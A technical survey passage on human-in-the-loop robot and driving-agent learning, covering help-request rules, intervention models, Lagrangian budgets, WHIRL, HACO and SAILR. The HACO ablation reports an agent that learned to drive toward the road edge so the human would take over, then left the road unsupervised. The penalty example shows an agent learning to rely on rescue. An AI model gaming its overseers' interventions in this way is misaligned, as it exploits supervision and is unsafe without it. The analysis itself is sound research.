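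### ThriftyDAgger: asking when a state is new or failure is likely

Learned rules for requesting help rarely calculate these costs. Most produce a score, and the agent asks for help when the score crosses a threshold. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the user choose how often the robot may ask and sets the thresholds to match. The robot learns by imitating a human, who takes control after each request until the robot can continue alone.

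The method uses two scores. For *novelty*, it trains five copies of the robot's policy on different samples of the human's data and measures how much their proposed actions vary. Large disagreement suggests that the human's examples do not cover the state. Other methods, which attach formal bounds to asking in unfamiliar situations, also start from this idea. For *risk*, the method learns

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, \mathbb{1}_{\text{goal}}(s_{t+k})\Big],$$

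where the run ends at the goal and the indicator is 1 only there. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the expectation is roughly the probability that the robot will finish the task. Risk can be high in a familiar state, for example when the robot has to fit a ring over a peg with little room for error.

Given a target rate $\alpha$, the robot asks for help when either score exceeds its $(1-\alpha)$ quantile over the states visited so far. At $\alpha = 0.01$, each score exceeds its threshold in only 1% of those states, but the two triggers together can fire on nearly 2%. The robot takes back control only when its proposed action is close to the human's and its risk is below the median. The gap between the two risk thresholds prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

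ThriftyDAgger has no intervention model, and its risk score is only a partial substitute for a constraint model. The score has the form of a safety critic but predicts task failure rather than harm. It would be high for a cart stuck in an empty aisle and low for one that reliably reached the loading bay by brushing past workers.

In the main simulated experiment, a person controlled a robot arm by keyboard to help it place a ring over a peg. Every method had 30 initial demonstrations and 10,000 steps of training. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger ask for help when they predict that the robot's action would differ from the human's, while HG-DAgger relies on a watching human to decide when to step in.

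| Method | Requests or takeovers | Human actions in training | Failed training runs | Success alone after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 25 of 73 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 30 of 67 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 0 of 83 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 87 | 936 | 9 of 81 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 60 | 2,555 | 18 of 80 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 10 of 86 | 73% |

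ThriftyDAgger asked the human to take over about a third less often than HG-DAgger's supervisor chose to, and it produced the best robot. But its takeovers were longer, so the human supplied about 2.4 times as many actions, and these extra examples may partly explain the better result. ThriftyDAgger's robot also failed ten times during training, while HG-DAgger's robot, which the supervisor watched, never failed. A failure meant not finishing within 175 steps, and the experiment did not measure safety violations.

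ThriftyDAgger's advantage over HG-DAgger only partly carried over to a block-stacking task. ThriftyDAgger made 153 requests for help, while HG-DAgger had 201 human takeovers. But ThriftyDAgger failed in 9 of 120 training runs and HG-DAgger in 1 of 125, and their final success rates were 52% and 56%. On a physical surgical robot that had to route a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger made 27 requests and failed in 2 of 21 training runs, while HG-DAgger had 31 takeovers and no failures in 20 runs. After training, the robot succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts with ThriftyDAgger and in 10 with HG-DAgger.

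Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. Between requests, the participants played a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, they handled 7.9 requests on average and the robots completed 9.2 tasks. With LazyDAgger, the averages were 10.0 requests and 5.1 tasks. When participants had to watch all three robots and choose when to step in, they took over 10.6 times on average, the robots completed 5.1 tasks, and the participants had no time for the game.

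Asking for help at a fixed rate suits a supervisor with limited time, but it does not guarantee any level of performance. *ASkDAgger* (2025) instead adjusts the threshold for asking to track a chosen sensitivity, specificity or minimum success rate.

### PAINT: asking for a reset after getting stuck

An agent using PAINT asks for help after something has gone wrong. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for reinforcement-learning agents that can get into *irreversible* states, from which they cannot recover alone. For instance, a robot arm that pushes an object off a table needs a person to pick the object up.

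PAINT learns a classifier $\hat R(s)$ that estimates the probability that a state is reversible. When this probability falls below 0.5, the agent asks for a reset. The classifier is a constraint model in which "unsafe" means irreversible. PAINT has no intervention model, since the human acts only on request.

Labelling a run takes few human judgements because once a state is irreversible, every later state before the reset is irreversible too. The label therefore changes at most once, and the human can find the change by judging the middle state, discarding the half whose labels are now known, and repeating. A run of 1,000 steps needs about 10 judgements instead of 1,000.

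The agent also learns to avoid irreversible states. PAINT treats every step after such a state as earning slightly less than the lowest possible reward. If the lowest reward is 0, PAINT's reward is 1 below that and $\gamma = 0.99$, an action that leads to an irreversible state has a value of $-1/(1-0.99)$, or −100. The agent can learn this value directly, without spending a long time stuck.

Xie and colleagues tested PAINT in simulation. The table shows the average number of resets and labels per training run. In the last task, the agent is a running robot that can flip onto its back.

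| Task | Resets | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Put a mug in place without dropping it out of reach | 80 | 1,021 |
| Insert a peg without dropping it off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Run at a changing target speed without flipping over | about 750 | 8,748 |

In the first two tasks, this came to roughly one reset per 25,000 steps, far fewer than with two other methods that request resets. In the running task, PAINT needed about as many resets as a comparison method that received the true label at every step, 3 million in total. The reset counts measure workload but are only a rough guide to safety, because they don't separate real violations from false alarms and they miss any irreversible state that the classifier failed to recognise.

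The threshold of 0.5 gives the two kinds of error equal weight. A needless reset wastes a little human time, but an agent that misclassifies an irreversible state as reversible may stay stuck for thousands of steps. Xie and colleagues warn that such errors could seriously delay the next request for help when irreversible states first appear late in training. The opposite error did no harm in a maze task. The classifier marked almost everything away from the path to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could have returned from, and this reduced the area the agent had to explore. The same error would do harm if the task later required the agent to go to those places.

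The rule is suitable when getting stuck only wastes time. If the irreversible event is a collision with a person, asking for help afterwards is too late, so the agent would need to predict whether an action is irreversible before taking it.

### AIM: asking when the human would have stepped in

The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), from *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, has an intervention model but no constraint model. The agent asks for help itself, instead of the human deciding when to step in.

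For the first two runs, an expert watches and takes over when necessary. AIM then learns a *proxy value function* $Q^I(s,a)$, a score that is meant to be higher when the human is more likely to intervene. Its main training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q^I(s,a_h)+1\big)^2 + f(a_r,a_h)\,\big(Q^I(s,a_r)-1\big)^2\Big],$$

where $a_h$ is the expert's action in a recorded state and $a_r$ is the action the agent would take there now. The function $f$ is 1 if the two actions differ by more than a tolerance, and 0 otherwise. The score therefore moves towards −1 for the expert's action and towards +1 for a clearly different one. A second objective passes the scores back to earlier steps, much as a safety critic passes back costs, so that the agent can ask before it makes a mistake.

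The agent asks for help when the current state's score is above the 95th percentile of the scores for states it has visited. It regains control when its action is again close enough to the expert's. Scores fall as the agent learns to act like the expert, but 5% of the stored states always score above the 95th percentile, so the request rate can fall only if new states score lower than the stored ones. In a small driving test, requests stopped after 4,000 steps, while ThriftyDAgger kept asking for help near obstacles.

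AIM and ThriftyDAgger differ on what makes a request useful. The AIM paper argues that a policy can be consistently wrong in a familiar state, where its copies agree and novelty is low. In its example, a car ahead suddenly turns right and the expert would intervene, but the uncertainty score does not rise. Hoque and colleagues object to relying on differences between the robot's and the human's actions, because a difference that is harmless when a gripper moves through empty space may ruin the task when the gripper closes on an object. AIM's score would count both differences as reasons to ask.

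The main experiment used a driving simulator with 50 training maps and 50 test maps. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of expert involvement, including steps when the expert watched as well as those when the expert drove. In a second experiment with the same limit, an agent had to find its way through rooms and doors.

| Method | Driving: steps controlled by expert | Driving: success | Rooms: steps controlled by expert | Rooms: success |
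|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 61% | 200 | 20% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 58% | 2,000 | 42% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 82% | 400 | 63% |
| Expert | – | 84% | – | 78% |

AIM nearly matched the expert in driving, and in the rooms task it needed far fewer expert actions than ThriftyDAgger. HG-DAgger used fewer expert actions than AIM in both tasks, but the expert had to watch throughout. When the scores were not passed back to earlier steps, AIM's driving success fell to 57%. The paper reports a lower safety cost for AIM in driving. During training, AIM's agent differed from the expert less often than ThriftyDAgger's did in states that called for sharp steering or braking.

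These results may overstate how well AIM would work with people. The expert was a neural network, and during the first two runs it intervened according to the same function $f$ that AIM uses to label actions. Human supervisors are less consistent, and the paper includes no study with human participants. It also reports the best saved version from each of five training runs, which favours all the learned methods.

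### SPARQ: asking when progress stalls

SPARQ, the method in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025), tracks a measure of progress, such as the distance to the goal or the average return, instead of using either model. It asks for help when progress drops by more than a set amount or fails to improve for a set number of steps, provided that some of the request budget remains and a waiting period has passed since the last question. The answer replaces the agent's next action, and each request subtracts a small amount from the reward.

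SPARQ's trigger resembles the stalls that led people to intervene in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, so it could serve as a crude substitute for an intervention model in ordinary robot training. It could not replace a constraint model, because a robot can make good progress while acting unsafely, as when a cart speeds towards a hidden worker.

Muraleedharan and Anamika tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. All agents trained for 50,000 steps:

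| Request rule | Success | Share of request budget used | Requests per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| Always ask | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |

SPARQ made half as many requests as always asking, but asking at random did just as well with slightly fewer requests. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which help is useful at almost any moment. They report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking and spread its requests more evenly. The experiment shows that some help is better than none, but it provides little evidence that a stall is a good time to ask, and it did not measure safety violations.

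None of these four methods weighs the probability of harm against the probability of a rescue. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* comes somewhat closer, with an alert policy for human-robot teams based on both how well the robot can manage alone and how much a human could help.

### An overconfident model removes the most useful requests

A request rule that compares costs depends on accurate probabilities. An overconfident constraint model pushes its estimates too close to 0 or 1. Suppose the cart's model squares the true odds. A danger of 5% has odds of 1 to 19, which become 1 to 361, so the estimate is 0.28%. The cart then meets 1,000 passages of three kinds, with nobody watching and a supervisor who answers correctly:

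| Number of passages | True $p$ | Overconfident estimate | Choice with true $p$ | Choice with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | Act | Act |
| 80 | 5% | 0.28% | Ask | Act |
| 20 | 30% | 15.5% | Ask | Ask |

With the true probabilities, the cart makes 100 requests and commits 0.9 violations on average. With the overconfident model, it makes 20 requests and commits 4.9 violations on average, although the model's estimates imply only 0.2. The total cost rises from 220 to 528. Counting only requests would make the overconfident cart look better, because it appears to reduce the supervisor's work by 80%.

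The lost requests were also the more valuable ones. Asking saves 1.1 compared with the next-best option, the detour, when the danger is 30%, and 1.85 when it is 5%. The saving is largest at 3%, where acting and the detour cost the same. This model removes every request at a true danger between about 1% and 9%, including those at 3%.

Without those requests, the cart also never gets the answers that could have corrected its estimates. A model trained only on actions the supervisor allowed can cause the same problem, because it too underestimates the danger.

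Rules based on percentiles, such as those in ThriftyDAgger and AIM, avoid this error. Squaring the odds does not change the order of the passages, so a cart that asks about the riskiest 10% would still ask about the same 100. But because the percentile fixes the number of requests, the cart would also ask about 10% of passages in an empty warehouse, and about no more than 10% when workers filled every aisle, even if it needed more help.

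Sometimes a model's confidence doesn't even rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on the causes of simulated robot failures. The models' stated confidence carried no information about whether their diagnoses were correct. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type examined, moving the "cannot be determined" option from last to first cut refusals from 78–100% to 0–6%. The models also asked for help about equally often when the penalty for asking changed fourfold.

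Recalibration cannot fix a confidence score that contains no information. Pathak and Krishna instead recommend measuring the robot's accuracy for each type of failure on separate test cases and applying the cost rule to that figure. The robot would then ask about every failure of a type it diagnoses badly, whatever its confidence score. In their tests, models that used images and did no better than always guessing the most common cause became 70–81% accurate when they asked a simulated human, who was right only 80% of the time.

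## Training the agent with both models

A request rule does not change the agent's policy. If the policy favors the narrow passage, the cart proposes it on every trip, and the rule has to trigger a request every time. The constraint model and the intervention model can also help train the policy so that the cart proposes fewer unsafe or unwelcome actions.

### Filters, penalties and budgets

A *filter* replaces an action before the agent carries it out, as the Blocker did in HIRL. It protects even an untrained agent, but what the agent learns depends on how the system records the replacement. For example, if the agent proposes driving on and the supervisor brakes instead, any safe outcome is the result of braking. If the system records it as the result of driving on, the agent learns that driving on was safe.

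A *penalty* changes the objective instead. The agent maximises

$$r(s,a) - w_p\,p(s,a) - w_q\,q(s,a),$$

where the weights $w_p$ and $w_q$ set how much a unit of danger and a unit of expected intervention count against the reward. Suppose a passage is unsafe with probability 5%, and the supervisor stops 90% of unsafe actions and 5% of safe ones, so that $q$ is 9.25%. With the earlier costs of 100 for a collision and 4 for a takeover, the penalty for driving in is $5 + 0.37 = 5.37$. The detour costs 3, so the cart learns to take it. If the designer counts only the collisions that the supervisor would miss, the penalty falls to $0.5 + 0.37 = 0.87$, and the cart learns to drive in and rely on rescue. An agent that will later work alone therefore needs the penalty on the full $p$.

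With *separate budgets*, the designer sets a limit on violations and a limit on human effort, and the training procedure finds the weights.

### One multiplier for each budget

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected reward of a policy, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected safety cost and $J_H(\pi)$ the expected human effort, with budgets $d_C$ and $d_H$. The Lagrangian combines them into one objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = J_R(\pi) - \lambda_C\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d_C\big) - \lambda_H\,\big(J_H(\pi) - d_H\big), \qquad \lambda_C, \lambda_H \ge 0.$$

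The multipliers $\lambda_C$ and $\lambda_H$ act as prices. The agent changes its policy to raise $\mathcal{L}$, and after each batch of experience the training procedure adjusts both prices:

$$\lambda_C \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_C + \eta_C(\hat J_C - d_C)\big), \qquad \lambda_H \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_H + \eta_H(\hat J_H - d_H)\big).$$

Hats mark estimates, and $\eta_C$ and $\eta_H$ are step sizes. Each Lagrange multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the corresponding budget and falls while the agent stays below it.

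Here is one update for the warehouse cart. Effort is the number of interruptions, which include interventions and help requests. All counts are per 1,000 actions.

| | Violations | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1 | 60 |
| Estimate for the current policy | 3 | 30 |
| Old multiplier | 20 | 1 |
| Step size | 5 | 0.01 |
| New multiplier | 20 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 30 | 1 + 0.01 × (30 − 60) = 0.7 |

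Suppose the cart could ask at every blind corner, which would prevent one violation and add 25 requests. Under the old penalties, this would save 20 in violation penalties but add 25 in request penalties, so the cart would not do it. Under the new penalties, it saves 30 and adds only 17.5, so the cart starts asking. The total of 55 interruptions is still within the budget.

The estimate of $J_C$ needs evidence other than interventions. Otherwise, a lapse in the supervisor's attention would lower both prices.

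The update also reacts late, because the penalty for a violation rises only after violations have occurred or the model has predicted them. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) object in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* that Lagrangian methods do not guarantee safety during training. They add that these methods are numerically less stable than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the policy and the penalties keep changing in response to each other.

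A single multiplier gives the penalty the same weight in every state, which is wasteful if only some states are difficult. SiLRI learns a separate weight for each state. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to robots that start from a large pretrained model. A network predicts how a person would correct the model's proposed movement. As in SiLRI, the robot may deviate more from what the human would do where corrections vary more, but BEE sets this tolerance separately for each direction of movement. It updates each state's multiplier with the same kind of rule as above.

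On three real tasks, the human intervention rate was 12%, 17% and 65% with BEE, compared with 23%, 62% and 85% for an earlier method that did not model corrections separately. BEE also succeeded more often on all three. But BEE does not predict whether a person will intervene or whether an action is unsafe, so these results are evidence for the optimisation method, not for the two models.

### When the budgets conflict

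A parked cart commits no violations and needs no help, so it satisfies any limits on violations and help. If no policy that keeps the cart working can meet both limits, the two penalty weights rise until the penalties outweigh the reward and the cart stops working.

The budgets can be impossible to meet only if the agent cannot freely stop, like a car in motorway traffic or a cart with a delivery quota. Suppose the cart's best policy that meets the quota without help commits 5 violations per 1,000 actions, and every 20 interruptions prevent one violation. At the limit of 60 interruptions, the cart still commits 2 violations. Reaching the limit of 1 violation would take 80 interruptions, so the cart cannot meet both budgets.

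Both multipliers then grow without bound, and the reward loses its influence on everything beyond the quota. If the agent adapts fully between updates, its behaviour averages out at a compromise between collisions and the supervisor's time that depends on the step sizes. With the step sizes in the table, the cart settles at about 71 interruptions and 1.4 violations. If $\eta_H$ is ten times larger, it settles at about 62 interruptions and 1.9 violations.

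A designer can make that decision explicitly by capping $\lambda_H$. The penalty for a violation then rises until the cart meets the safety budget. This takes 80 interruptions, 20 more than the workload budget allows, so the warehouse would need to provide that much more supervision. If nobody can supply it, the remaining options are a smaller quota or a different task.

### WHIRL: a world model that predicts takeovers

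*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents WHIRL, a method for training a robot arm with a 16-joint hand on predictions of both failure and human takeover. A person takes over by pressing a foot pedal, then steers the arm with a handheld controller and the fingers with a sensor glove. The system records the pedal's state at every step and uses these records as labels for the intervention model.

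The robot starts from a policy that imitates 15 to 30 demonstrations. That policy stays fixed, and reinforcement learning adds a small correction to its actions. A network called the *actor* chooses the correction, and a value function called the *critic* scores the result.

Alongside these, WHIRL trains a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow an action. It first compresses the robot's observations into 256 numbers. Several output branches, called heads, then make separate predictions about the next step:

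| Head | Prediction | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics (five networks) | The next compressed state | Critic; the networks' disagreement penalises the actor |
| Reward | Whether the robot earns the task reward | Critic and actor |
| Termination | Whether the run ends | Critic; also penalises the actor |
| Intervention | Whether the human is in control | Penalises the actor only |

The intervention head is an intervention model that estimates $q$ one step ahead. Its labels cover every step with the pedal down, not only the start of a takeover. The termination head serves as a rough constraint model. Yin and colleagues use it to represent drops and slips, which are task failures but only sometimes dangerous.

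The actor tries to increase the critic's score and also the quantity

$$U = \hat r - 1.0\,\hat f - 0.4\,\hat q - 1.0\,u,$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\hat f$ the predicted probability of termination, $\hat q$ the predicted probability of human control, and $u$ the disagreement among the five dynamics networks. Failure is the outcome to avoid. Takeover serves as an earlier warning, because the operator usually steps in before the failure happens. Disagreement marks states that the model has seen too rarely to predict well.

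WHIRL uses fixed weights instead of budgets, so it trades off failures and takeovers at a fixed rate. Suppose two grips have the same predicted reward and a disagreement of 0.02. One has a 2% chance of failure and a 30% chance of takeover, for a total penalty of $0.02 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.16$. The other has a 5% chance of failure and a 5% chance of takeover, for a total of 0.09. The second grip gets the smaller penalty even though it is more likely to fail.

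The training procedure also multiplies $U$ by a gate between 0 and 1 that shrinks as disagreement grows. The gate is 0.5 at a disagreement of 0.03, 0.12 at 0.05, and below 0.01 at 0.08. It protects the actor from bad predictions, but it also makes all three penalties, including the one for disagreement, nearly vanish in very unfamiliar states.

### Why the critic does not see predicted takeovers

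The world model also gives the critic extra training targets. For an action the actor proposes, the target is

$$y = \hat r + \gamma\,(1 - \hat f)\,Q(\hat z', a),$$

where $\hat z'$ is the predicted next state and $a$ is the proposed action. The reward, termination and dynamics heads all contribute to this target, and the intervention head does not.

Yin and colleagues left the $\hat q$ penalty out of the reward because $\hat q$ predicts the operator's behaviour, which depends on habit and attention as well as real risk. A critic passes every penalty back to earlier states. Suppose a nervous operator takes over with probability 10% at each step of a harmless approach that lasts one second, or 20 steps. The actor's term subtracts 0.04 at each step. If the reward included the same penalty, the critic would add it up over the whole approach. With WHIRL's discount factor of 0.97, the value at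 the start would fall by about 0.6, and the robot might learn to avoid approaching the object at all. RLIF, by contrast, uses interventions as the entire reward.

The separation keeps the operator's habits from affecting the critic's estimate of the task reward, but some still influence the policy because the actor responds to both terms. The separation also limits how far ahead the agent can anticipate takeovers. If a takeover is unlikely in the next step but certain in ten, $\hat q$ does not reflect the later takeover.

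### What WHIRL achieved

Yin and colleagues compared four methods on five tasks with the real robot. The fixed imitation policy learned nothing further. ResFiT added a learned correction without human help. The third method, residual learning with takeovers, let the operator intervene and trained the critic on the interventions, but had no world model. The table shows successes in trials without human help after training:

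| Task | Imitation | ResFiT | With takeovers | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 20 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 19 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Pick up and place | 13 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Pull a drawer open | 11 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open, fill and close a drawer | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

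WHIRL succeeded 17 to 27 percentage points more often than the best alternative on each task. Operator takeovers helped much only when combined with a world model. Without one, they brought almost no benefit over ResFiT, which used no operator during training.

WHIRL also needed less human control during training. On the drawer-pulling task, the operator controlled 11.3% of steps over the last five runs without the world model and 1.8% with it. The 84% reduction that the paper's abstract gives as its upper figure comes from this comparison, so it describes the end of training on one task, not the total effort. On the three picking tasks, both methods eventually needed no intervention, but WHIRL reached that point sooner.

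Each result comes from one training run with one operator, who knew which method was running. The differences from the method with takeovers on the two drawer tasks could be due to chance ($p \approx 0.09$ and $p \approx 0.08$). The paper reports failures after training but not the total number of violations during training.

Yin and colleagues tested where the gain came from on the LEGO and drawer-pulling tasks. When they set the weight on $\hat q$ to zero but kept the rest of the world model, the robot took longer to reach the point where it needed almost no human control, and it took longest without any world model. On the drawer task, full WHIRL needed more intervention at first, probably because the intervention head had too few examples to learn from.

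The operator took over only if the robot was about to leave its workspace or had dropped or lost its grip on an object that it could still grasp. Takeovers and failures therefore largely coincided. The experiments show that predicted takeovers help when the operator follows such a rule strictly, but do not show whether they help when a supervisor also steps in out of impatience or nerves.

### HACO: learning from takeovers while reducing them

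Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) has no reward function and no explicit constraint model. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained it in a driving simulator while a person kept their hands on a steering wheel, ready to take over.

HACO learns two value functions. The *proxy value* $Q(s,a)$ stands in for the missing reward. During a takeover, training raises the proxy value of the human's action and lowers that of the action the agent proposed, and a Bellman update then spreads these preferences to earlier steps. The *intervention value* $Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)$ predicts the future cost of takeovers, so it is a long-range intervention model. The policy maximises

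$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\big],$$

where the middle term rewards variety in the agent's actions, so that it explores what the human allows.

A takeover has a cost only at its first step, and the cost depends on how far the agent's action $a_n$ points away from the human's action $a_h$:

$$C = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\|a_n\|\,\|a_h\|}.$$

Suppose an action consists of a steering value and a throttle value, with negative throttle for braking. If the agent accelerates at (0, 1) and the human brakes at (0, −1), the cost is 2, the maximum. If the agent chooses (0.1, 0.5) and the human chooses (−0.1, 0.5), the cost is about 0.08.

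The formula above allows for slow human reactions. By the time the driver takes the wheel, the agent may already be correcting its own mistake. With a fixed penalty, the agent would be punished for that correction, while the formula gives only a small penalty because the agent and the driver are now doing nearly the same thing.

Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, of which the human controlled about 8,300. The table compares the result with four other methods. Violations are collisions with vehicles or obstacles.

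| Method | Training steps | Violations in training | Success in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a collision penalty (SAC) | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% |
| Lagrangian version of the same algorithm | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 73% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% |
| Intervention-weighted imitation (IWR) | 50,000 | 77 | 64% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% |

The low number of violations was mostly due to the human, since HG-DAgger had almost as few even though it hardly learned to drive. HACO's own contribution was learning a good policy from little data. After training, HACO committed about as many violations per drive as the two reinforcement-learning agents.

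Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the expected discounted number of unsafe steps during training. The limit depends on how often the human acts unsafely and how often the human misses an unsafe action, but not on what the agent has learned. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 0.02 when both error rates are one in 10,000 and above 2 when both are one in 100.

The ablations show why the form of the penalty matters:

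| Version | Violations per test drive | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Full HACO | 0.79 | 83% |
| Human takes over less often, for longer | 0.87 | 40% |
| Constant cost of 1 per takeover | 0.42 | 0% |
| No penalty for takeovers | 1.07 | 0% |

With the constant cost, the car stayed at its starting point, like the parked cart, so it looks safer than full HACO if we count only violations. Without any penalty, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road. The proxy value describes the agent and the human acting together, and near the edge the human always took over and drove well, so the agent learned to make the human take over. When nobody could take over, the car left the road.

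Both failures are instructive, but they come from very few runs, mostly single runs with one person. Full HACO also drove cautiously and often gave way at junctions, because human drivers tend to slow down when they rescue a car. The penalty for takeovers does not correct this habit, since the agent learned it by imitating the rescues.

The same design can include additional costs. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate value function for the disturbance the car causes to the traffic behind it.

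### SAILR: a filter with a guarantee

HACO's car learned to depend on the human because takeovers had good consequences for it. Wagener and colleagues' method, SAILR, removes those consequences. A filter hands control to a cautious backup policy $\mu$ whenever the agent proposes a dangerous action, but in the agent's training data the run ends there with a reward of −1, and nothing $\mu$ does afterwards is included.

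The filter uses a safety critic $\bar Q(s,a)$, which estimates the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action $a$ and the backup policy acts from then on. It blocks an action if

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

which means that the action is more dangerous than the backup by more than a threshold $\eta$. This difference is called an *advantage*.

A fixed limit on $\bar Q$ can lead to the riskier action when every option is dangerous. Suppose the cart is already sliding on a wet ramp, where braking has a 70% chance of leading to a collision and steering aside has a 60% chance. A 20% limit would block both actions, and the backup would brake. The advantage rule permits steering aside because it is safer than the backup. In a dry aisle, where braking carries a 1% risk and driving on carries a 30% risk, the advantage rule blocks driving on.

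Because a blocked action ends the run with a penalty, any ordinary algorithm can train the agent, with no multipliers to adjust. If the trained policy falls short of the best possible result in this modified task by at most $\varepsilon$, then its discounted probability of becoming unsafe without the filter is at most

$$\bar Q(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon,$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $\sigma$ measures how far the critic underestimates danger from one step to the next. With a backup that fails 1% of the time, $\varepsilon = 0.02$, and both $\sigma$ and $\eta$ at zero, the limit is 3%. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta$ rises to just 0.001, the limit rises to 13%, because a small tolerance at each step adds up over the run. The guarantee is therefore useful only with a very accurate or deliberately pessimistic critic.

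SAILR also cannot learn the best policy if that policy would often trigger the filter, and the reward it may lose grows in proportion to how often that would happen.

The proof requires the filter to allow at least one action in every state. Otherwise, the agent may gain more by collecting reward on the way to a state where the filter blocks every action and accepting the penalty there. The advantage rule meets this condition automatically.

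Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated point robot and on a two-legged running robot that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR committed far fewer violations during training than three methods that handle the constraint directly, and on the running robot it earned about as much reward after training as one of the best-known of those methods. A simpler filter for the running robot checked only the predicted height after the next action. It prevented every violation during training, but the agent was consistently unsafe once the filter was removed, probably because the filter permitted no action in some states.

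SAILR has a constraint model but no intervention model, because its interventions follow a known rule. Replacing that rule with a human supervisor would weaken the guarantee. A nervous supervisor who stops every cart at the passage, whatever it does, leaves no permitted action there, and an inattentive one allows actions that the rule would block.

### A threshold that follows recent safety

A filter that is never loosened can hold back an agent that has become safe. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adjust the filter as training proceeds. Their student learns to change lanes on a simulated motorway, and a teacher policy from a simpler driving task takes over when the student gets into danger. The teacher is a program rather than a person, and it keeps control until the run ends.

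The safety cost rises from 0 as the gap to another vehicle falls below 1.2 seconds of driving. At 20 metres per second the safe gap is 24 metres, so a gap of 17 metres costs 0.29. The teacher intervenes after a step whose cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which changes after each stretch of training:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.5\,(r^* - \hat r),$$

within fixed limits. Here $\hat r$ is the recent share of steps under the teacher's control and $r^*$ is a reference rate, with 5% giving the best reward. If $\tau$ is 0.30 and the teacher has controlled 1% of recent steps, the threshold rises to 0.32 and the student may continue at a gap of 17 metres. If the teacher has controlled 15%, the threshold falls to 0.25 and the same gap triggers a takeover.

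Unlike a workload budget, the rule makes interventions more likely when they exceed the reference rate, on the assumption that frequent interventions indicate danger. But a higher threshold reduces interventions even if the student drives no better, and the lower rate then leads the rule to raise the threshold further. In the experiments the student improved quickly enough for this not to matter, and the safety cost fell to a low level with reference rates from 0.1% to 10%. If a human teacher's attention lapsed, the resulting drop in interventions would also raise the threshold.

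The method also has an ordinary Lagrange multiplier for safety, which it reuses to set how strongly the critic favours actions that the teacher would choose. Advice therefore affects the critic strongly while the student is over its safety budget, and less as the student becomes safer.

In simulated traffic, the student crashed in 1–2% of test runs, compared with 5–6% for PPO-Lagrangian. In a replay of recorded motorway traffic, the student crashed in 9% of runs and PPO-Lagrangian in 15%, so much of the student's safety did not carry over to real driving patterns. When Huang and colleagues replaced the moving threshold with a fixed intervention setting, crashes in medium traffic rose from 1% to 6%. They bound how far the reward of the teacher and student together can depart from the teacher's, but they do not guarantee safety.

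### Which parts the studies removed

To show that an agent benefits from both models, an experiment has to remove each one separately and then both together. The table shows how close the four main studies in this section come to that:

| Method | Constraint model removed | Intervention model removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHIRL | Not tested | Two tasks: human control takes longer to fade | Only with the whole world model: success falls by 17–30 points |
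| HACO | Has none | Car drives towards the edge of the road | Not applicable |
| SAILR | Not tested in the main experiments | Has none; a rule intervenes | Not applicable |
| Transfer with a teacher | Not tested | Has none; a fixed setting in place of the moving threshold raises crashes from 1% to 6% | Not applicable |

Only WHIRL has both takeover and failure signals. Yin and colleagues tested it without the takeover penalty, but they never removed only the failure penalty. When they removed the whole world model, they also removed the reward and dynamics heads, which train the critic. Their experiments therefore don't show whether predicting failure adds anything once the robot can predict takeovers.

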